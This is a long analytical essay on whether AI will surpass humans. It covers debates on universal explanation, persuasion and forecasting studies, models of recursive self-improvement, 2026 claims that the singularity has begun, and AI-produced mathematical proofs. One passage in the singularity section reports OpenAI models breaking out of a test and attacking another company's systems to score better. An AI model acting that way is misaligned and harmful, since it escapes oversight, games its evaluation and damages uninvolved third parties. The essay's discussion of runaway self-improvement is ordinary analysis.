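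But someone who can carry out any computation may still be unable to understand every explanation. A clerk can follow a program's steps by hand and get the right answer without knowing what it means. Deutsch also has to assume that every explanation breaks into pieces that a person can grasp and put together. One test of this assumption is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must differ. Its first proof, in 1976, used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. A mathematician can understand why checking those cases is enough, but nobody keeps them all in mind. Deutsch could fairly call this human understanding with help from a machine. But if an important explanation had no short summary, we might have to trust the machine's result without understanding it.

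Even if Deutsch is right, his view leaves room for what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a humanlike mind that runs much faster, and that would be enough for machines to take over science. Someone working by hand at one operation a second would need about 32 million years to do what Carlsmith estimates a brain does in one second. A person who lives for 80 years can't learn an explanation that takes 10,000 years to learn, even if they could understand it in principle.

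The satire's person on a chair resembles Deutsch's universal explainer, since being able to get taller without limit doesn't make anyone as tall as a crane. But the comparison is a little unfair to Deutsch, because he can appeal to a mathematical theory of universal computers, and the chair argument has no comparable theory to support it.

### People and their tools

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that a brain achieves little by itself. A human brain placed in the body of an octopus might not survive for long, and a child who grows up without other people doesn't learn to speak normally. Most of what a modern person uses to solve problems comes from language, books and institutions. Chollet also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs mostly lead fairly ordinary lives. He concluded that no machine could become vastly more capable just by improving its own "brain".

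In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate should be about power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. Modern people differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, but can change the planet's climate. In that sense, they say, we are already superintelligent compared with people who lived before technology. They expect AI to extend our abilities in the same way, and see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people who have its help.

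They are right that human power has grown enormously without any matching change in the brain. But culture isn't enough without a brain that can absorb it. In the early 1930s two American psychologists raised a young chimpanzee with their own baby for nine months, and the chimpanzee never learned to talk. Language models have absorbed a good deal of our culture from text, and they can also use software tools, so they are not the isolated minds that Chollet's examples describe.

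It is less clear that a person with AI will always be a match for AI alone. This is the satire's argument about adding a person to a machine, which works better for size than for thought. Adding a person always increases the total size, but a person who overrules a better player makes the team worse. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that was open to grandmasters with computers. Programs have since improved so much that, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, the human in such a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

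They think chess is unusual because it rewards very fast calculation, which few real tasks do. When a task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people keep control of the whole. This may describe most work today. But the comparison they propose is meaningful only while the person improves the result. Someone who approves whatever the machine suggests may keep legal authority over it but contributes no intelligence.

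### A prediction about persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that could test their view. They believe that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance makes some mistakes unavoidable, and that people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at two such tasks, least of all when those people work in teams and have simple software to help them. One task is forecasting geopolitical events such as election results, and the other is talking someone into doing something that goes against their own interests.

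Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published a large study of persuasion the following year, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They asked people in an online survey to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each participant then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

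| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
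| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues and could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. Even so, the researchers estimated that the best individual debater was 4 points less persuasive than the AI systems.

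The AI systems' main advantage was speed. Their replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second to begin, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI systems to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims they made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI systems therefore seem to have won by saying more rather than by finding better arguments.

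The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

This doesn't refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. People give up nothing by changing an opinion in a survey. Giving away a pound costs them a little, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed an earlier experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus, and objected that people often donate to charity voluntarily. They were thinking of persuading someone to do something dangerous. The study also didn't test people working with AI. Its human persuaders couldn't even paste in text they had prepared.

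The results do undermine the reason for the prediction. If trained people were already close to the limit of persuasion, no AI could have beaten world-class debaters by 4 points out of 100 when the debaters themselves managed fewer than 10. The advantage came from speed, but that hardly weakens this point, because a campaign that uses AI has no reason to slow it down. Narayanan and Kapoor had named speed as a real human limitation but thought it irrelevant to most tasks, and in text conversations it mattered a great deal.

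Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by people had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. They also found no lasting effect on donations. These results come from conversations with strangers in a paid survey, so they may not apply well to voters who can close the chat window, or to persuasion by a friend.

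### A prediction about forecasting

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups for the first time. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs these contests, in which hundreds of entrants estimate the chances of events over about four months. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

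*AI as Normal Technology* is about trained humans, particularly in teams, and the cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Metaculus ran a closer test earlier in the year, comparing the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of ten leading AI systems on 99 questions. On a scale where zero is a tie, the AI team scored −1.25, a narrow loss that could easily have been due to chance. It had scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every AI system.

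Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, are an even harder standard to match. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, and the institute estimated statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed record of human performance. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself admits that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with human superforecasters for autumn 2026.

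The reply *AI Is Not Normal Technology* treats both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions as already false or soon to be. That is premature for forecasting, where they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, and so far it has roughly matched them. Many of the forecasting questions were also about business, health or technology rather than geopolitics. AI may be weaker on conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts thought AI was still worse than the top superforecasters at these.

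We would expect AI and people to perform about equally well at this stage whether or not people are near the limit of intelligence. If they are near it, AI will level off at about the human standard; otherwise, it is passing that standard as it improves.

It will be hard to tell, because forecasting scores depend mostly on luck that no skill can remove. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster will average 0.21 on events like it, and one who says 60% every time will average 0.22. It therefore takes a great many questions to show that one forecaster is better.

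Alexander describes a 2010 study that seems to support a low ceiling. It found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for film takings. He replies that sports leagues deliberately keep their teams evenly matched, which makes the results hard to predict. Guessing 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25. The markets improved on that by about 0.04 for sports, but Metaculus's professionals improve on it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions, so world events are evidently more predictable than the sports results.

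Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, human or AI, had clearly beaten that price. The price may be close to the best possible forecast, which would fit a low ceiling, or better forecasters might still beat it.

The ceiling also depends on how much a forecaster can find out. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes that its system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He says an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. An election that seems unpredictable to someone with one evening to research it may look much more predictable to a system that has read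 every local newspaper. Some error that seems unavoidable may therefore arise only because people don't have time to read enough.

Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters at about 70%, but his estimates of the possible gain are modest. He imagines an event that will happen, and that a market of skilled human forecasters gives a 50% chance. Extrapolating from past improvements in forecasting and chess, he estimates that the best possible AI would give it, on average, a chance of between 54% and 62%. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't say how large a lead would count as meaningful, and acknowledged that their predictions needed to be more precise. They might not consider a four-point lead meaningful, but it would be worth a lot of money to anyone who bets on thousands of questions.

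## Whether machine intelligence can speed up its own growth

People who expect machines to surpass humans suddenly mostly rely on Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Once machines did the work of improving machines, each improvement would help produce the next, and machines might go from human ability to far beyond it within a few years. Most of the later dispute is about a step Good left out of his brief argument.

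### The missing step

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed people at designing machines. But he didn't say how much better the next machine would be, or how long it would take to design. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the machines run short of something else they need.

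The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing step in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He called a human-level machine AI, a machine more intelligent than any person AI+, and a machine as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse AI++. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
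3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a much longer timeline than Kurzweil's. Each of his premises also assumes that nothing prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

For the first premise, Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it, so engineers should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how they do it. Parents already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't adjust that method to produce something far cleverer. Chalmers expected engineers to use a method they could extend, for instance by adding hardware or improving the program.

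The third premise describes the explosion itself, in which a machine slightly better than us at design builds one slightly better than itself, and so on. This chain goes far only if a gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligence, which Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*. If every machine is 10% better than the one before, the fiftieth is 117 times as good as the original. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% better than the original.

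Chalmers thought the gains might even grow. He compared Alan Turing with an average person and argued that a fairly small difference in ability explained why Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. This is weak evidence, because other people had already done the work Turing built on, and most people as clever as he was have not invented anything comparable.

### One exponent, three futures

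A simple equation shows how much depends on the proportionality thesis:

dI/dt = k I^p

Here I is the machines' intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it is rising, k sets the initial pace, and p is how strongly current intelligence affects further progress. The table starts with I = 1 and k = 0.5 per year.

| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
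| 9 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | No finite value |

When p is one, as in the proportionality thesis, intelligence grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. When p is above one, the percentage rises, and intelligence in the equation becomes infinite at a definite date. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so something the equation leaves out must run short before then.

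When p is below one, the percentage growth rate falls, but intelligence still grows without limit. With p = 0.8, it reaches 243 times its starting level after twenty years. Showing that p is below one therefore answers Good's claim about an explosion, but not the claim that machines will far surpass people.

The dispute is hard to settle from experience because, as the first row shows, the three results are within 5% of one another after a year, and nobody can measure intelligence that accurately. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by studying *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises when a better program needs less computation to train a model of the same ability. By their figures, the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026.

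### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists have measured something like p in other fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doubling is part of the hardware trend Kurzweil used for his forecasts, and it stayed steady because companies kept hiring more researchers.

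The roughly 18-fold rise in chip research effort implies that p was about 0.8. Over about four decades, chip density doubled some 21 times, a two-millionfold increase. If a fixed team's output is proportional to I^p, where I is chip density, the team must grow in proportion to I^(1−p) to keep growth steady. With p at 0.8, that is two million to the power of 0.2, or about 18. Chips were among the more favourable cases. In crop farming and medicine, research effort also rose steeply, but progress was much slower.

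However, Bloom and colleagues studied human researchers, and better chips do not turn into people. A better AI system can do research itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model of this, p becomes a sum:

p = a + (b × c)

Bloom and colleagues measured a, the effect of past progress on the difficulty of further progress. The other two numbers, b and c, describe a loop in which a 1% gain in software efficiency makes AI c% more capable, and a 1% gain in AI capability speeds up discovery by b%. With a at 0.8, growth would accelerate if the loop contributed more than 0.2. An explosion can therefore happen even as ideas get harder to find, provided the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

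Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this reply in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. Software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. They therefore asked whether doubling total research effort at least doubles software efficiency. If it does, fully automated research could keep accelerating with no new chips, which they considered plausible but uncertain. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated that doubling research effort about doubles efficiency, which is almost exactly Eth and Davidson's threshold.

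The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest opposing case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that it would be extraordinary for growth to keep accelerating until machines far surpass us, and that supporters of the hypothesis haven't offered strong enough evidence for it. He points to the difficulty of finding ideas, physical limits, and bottlenecks. Suppose that waiting for experiments takes 30% of a research project's time, and that AI makes the rest instantaneous. The project then goes a little over three times as fast, and extra intelligence can't speed it up any further.

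Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the quantities behind it. Computers have become exponentially faster, but chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate. This objection depends on the scale, because chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much, and a player rated 800 points above, a hundred times as much. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in odds. Neither scale measures how much a better AI system contributes to research, which is what an intelligence explosion depends on.

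He replies to Chalmers's example of Turing that evidence about small differences between people covers, at most, the start of the process. That is right, and it should rule out confidence that acceleration would continue very far. But even a short explosion could matter. In the table, growth with p = 1.2 that stopped after nine years would still have multiplied intelligence 100,000-fold.

### Chips, experiments and data

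The equation also assumes that intelligence is the only thing AI research needs. Laboratories need chips to test ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a thousand brilliant programs share the chips that a hundred people used before, most will spend their time waiting. The central uncertainty is whether cleverer researchers could manage with fewer experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two economists who also worked on the model, tried to estimate this from AI companies' past spending, but their results were inconclusive.

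Better algorithms may also require more computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had mostly helped models trained at very large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals training computation multiplied by the smaller of computation and algorithmic efficiency. If computation stays at 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but further gains in efficiency add nothing until new data centres increase computation.

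They think temporary spurts are likely. If AI improves one part of a training program and people must improve the rest, progress stalls once the neglected part uses most of the resources. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. An acceleration might also be narrow, making AI better at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without much improving its judgement elsewhere. In that case, machines would rapidly get better at improving machines, with little effect on the rest of the economy.

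More capable AI could ease some of these limits by earning more revenue, which companies can spend on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this wider loop could produce acceleration even if the software loop alone could not. It would be slower, because it needs buildings and power supplies, and because local residents can oppose construction. Such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

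### How much research AI already does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI speeds up its own development. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software, and that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. But the amount of code is a poor measure of progress, because engineers who can get code for almost nothing will ask for a lot more of it, including much that nobody would have paid a person to write.

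Other tests come closer to research. In one that Shivam describes, a model had to make training code run faster. It averaged a 52-fold speedup, compared with about fourfold for a skilled person. In another, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and closed 97% of the gap between starting performance and the best achievable, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic also compared its models with its researchers at deciding what to do next in a project. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the April 2026 model did better than the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025.

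In September, Anthropic combined many such judgements into an index and estimated that Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, always with people supervising. Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models to rate the work. It also reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

These two findings are consistent, because if Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the pace of research would rise by only about a third. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half of the total time. The share of work that AI leads can therefore rise steeply before the pace changes much, and automating the last few tasks that need a person speeds up research far more than automating the first few.

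Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Making software about 2.7 times as efficient raises the score by about 6.5 points. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, that 6.5-point gain must also multiply research productivity by at least 2.7, or about 15% per point.

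They then estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required roughly a ninefold gain.

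Even the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated, and a separate survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. Even if engineers work faster, their experiments still take just as long to run.

On the other hand, the 15% threshold is uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that it grows tenfold. With that estimate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19% per point.

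A reasonable best guess is therefore that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the error could easily be larger than the gap between 9% and 15%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise and don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon. As one sign of this, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems rose a hundredfold in six months. The company evidently finds these systems worth the computing power, but the increase doesn't measure what it discovered with them.

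### Has the singularity begun?

Musk, Altman and Clark all announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun, as did Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. The Collisons told their investors in August that the world had entered it on 1 January. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) dates Musk's first such statement to January, six months before Altman's. Clark made the most careful case, in his October lecture to the International Monetary Fund.

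The announcements are premature by Good's definition, because machines do not yet design their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a system that could design and develop its own successor with no human help, and adds "We are not there yet". Bostrom replied that one thing current models lack is the ability to keep learning from their work. Using one is therefore like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", as he is quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Russell also based his judgment on how much of OpenAI's own research AI could do.

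Vinge's definition is easier to apply loosely. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, quotes his claim that progress speeds up "when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". As evidence, Clark describes AI systems that supplied key ideas in mathematics, helped to design viruses and drugs, and operated laboratory equipment. He notes that research productivity has been falling for half a century, as Bloom and colleagues found, and argues that AI will reverse the decline.

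Clark describes something closer to the approach to Vinge's singularity than to the singularity itself. His examples show AI contributing to discoveries, sometimes decisively, but in most of them people still chose the problems and tested the results, so it would be an exaggeration to say that a greater intelligence was driving progress. Clark also expects science in general to accelerate only "in the coming years". And Vinge thought that nobody could see past the singularity, whereas Clark was advising economists on how to plan for what comes next.

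The Collisons' evidence is about business. Kahn reports that new sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, and that the number of companies formed through one of its services more than doubled. AI may well have caused this, but a boom in one-person firms doesn't show that AI is improving AI. Faster releases of new AI models are also ambiguous evidence. Shivam cites figures showing that the time between releases of Anthropic's leading models shrank from 444 days to about 60, but a company can release more often by making each improvement smaller.

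The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, complains that none of the company heads has defined "singularity". He thinks no singularity will come this decade, and argues that people can still switch the machines off. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who says that a true singularity would involve AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself. Jackson was responding to an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another company's systems to score better.

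Marcus's complaint about definitions is a fair criticism of Musk and Altman, though less so of Clark. But the test he and Jackson set is stricter than Good's definition of an intelligence explosion, which doesn't require machines to have independent goals or resist being switched off. Machines that designed better machines on a company's instructions would fully meet Good's definition.

Most of the people making these announcements stand to profit if others believe them. Altman and Musk run companies that sell AI, and Stripe earns fees from the new businesses its founders were celebrating. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which filed its share prospectus nine days after his lecture. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports estimates of the company's value from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the prospectus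 as presenting a plan built around recursive self-improvement and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train".

Self-interest doesn't make the claims false, and people with no financial stake have taken the possibility seriously for decades. In July, more than 1,100 researchers, many of them at AI companies, asked governments to prepare ways of slowing development in case automated research begins to compound. Those companies would lose money if governments acted on the request.

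A prospectus is a useful check on the speeches because American law makes a company liable for misleading investors, though it also encourages lawyers to list every risk they can think of. People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning in its filing that AI might advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report on an amended version, adds that the company expected it might soon cross its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress". Anthropic had not found that any of its current models had crossed that threshold, but admitted that it had sometimes been slow to notice such accelerations.

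## What present AI systems show about passing human limits

Whether an AI system has passed a human limit depends on which people we compare it with. The easiest standard is an average person, which a pocket calculator meets for arithmetic. A harder standard is the best person in a field. The hardest is an organised group with good tools, such as a research institute or a whole profession, whose members divide the work and correct one another's mistakes. Groups make most discoveries, so anyone who expects machines to take over invention needs evidence that they can outdo groups. By the end of 2026, AI systems had arguably met all three standards in mathematics, but they were still unreliable at more ordinary long tasks.

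### Ordinary people and unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how well a player copes with something new. The player enters a simple game without instructions, works out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and scores higher for using fewer actions. People can solve all the games, but in March 2026 the best AI system scored only 0.5%. In September, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model of that name had scored 99.9%. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* notes that the model scored 62.7% on the test's standard interface.

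The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that controls what a model sees and what it can keep. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long game produces more than that, so the harness must drop or shorten some of it. According to Vellum, when Astra runs in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, it keeps notes and can search its earlier work instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary. The harness behind the 99.9% score also used OpenAI's own method of managing text, while the standard harness treats every company's model the same way.

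The lower score is better for comparing models with each other, but the higher score may be fairer for comparing a model with people, since a human player remembers what happened ten minutes ago without special software. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the foundation's human baseline on 96% of the levels. The gap between the harnesses suggests that the model can work out an unfamiliar game but needs help to keep track of a long one. Even without that help, models' scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months.

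### Experts and hard problems

FrontierMath is a mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Most of the problems are unpublished, so a model can't look up their answers, though it may search for relevant papers and run code. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, so that a computer can check it.

When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. The first two scores below are from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the other three are from OpenAI's announcement of Astra, as reported by Vellum.

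| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The last three scores fit 30, 36 and 40 right answers out of 41. Nobody has tested a mathematician on the whole set, but the problems come from so many specialities that probably no one person could match Astra. The test can't show that a machine has outdone mathematicians as a group, however, because the people who wrote the problems knew the answers and together would score 100%.

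### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems don't have that ceiling. OpenAI's first claim to have solved some was a mistake. In October 2025 one of its managers, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* quotes the reply from Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems. He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers he had missed.

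In February 2026 OpenAI tried a fairer test, First Proof, in which leading mathematicians set ten problems from their own research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the problems required full proofs that only experts could judge. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts thought at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct, but found an error in one OpenAI had been confident about.

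By August, OpenAI was publishing previously unknown results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the model with the mathematical arguments and OpenAI's staff with preparing the manuscripts. OpenAI said that no one had made progress on the main result for any of the ten problems in at least a decade, and that each solution had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

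On 6 October, OpenAI published a much larger release of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so it published results on about one in eleven. The true success rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, or lower, because some manuscripts give partial solutions and others may be wrong. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports the company's claim that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

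Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859, and few problems in science had received as much attention from as many able people.

The Riemann proof is the best evidence so far that a system including AI can outdo a whole profession. The October results are weaker evidence, because a problem can stay open for decades if few people work on it. Several mathematicians thought some of OpenAI's questions were so specific that the model had probably come up with them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

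Both results depended on people as well as machines. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes Alpöge as steering the project towards a promising approach, after which Claude made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London, called the proof in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built. A mathematician working with an AI system therefore solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years, and the system seems to have supplied much of the hardest part.

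### How far mathematicians have checked the results

Many of these proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why having one program check another isn't circular. Lean's checker is a small program that, unlike a language model, applies fixed rules of logic. Programmers have also rewritten it in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

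In late November, about 42% of the main October results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae. OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts within a day because a sign error ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be right or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence about the error rate, since experts have not yet worked through most of the rest.

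One reason for the delay is that many of the manuscripts are hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems on the list, tried to read the solution, and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his work. But 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays the interview, reports that nobody had verified the proof and Kim didn't know whether anybody understood it.

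A successful Lean check proves only the statement written in the code. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

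A valid proof may also establish less than its announcement suggests. In October OpenAI said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object, and that this was part of another famous prize problem. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the problem's official description excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties, which OpenAI's did not. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* he adds that a model the company presented as completing the Standard Model of particle physics has no Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. Woit writes as an angry critic, but readers can check the exclusion in the official description.

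The Riemann proof has passed much stricter tests. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Lean's shared library of mathematics before Alpöge's proof appeared.
- Dozens of people ran the code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
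- Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

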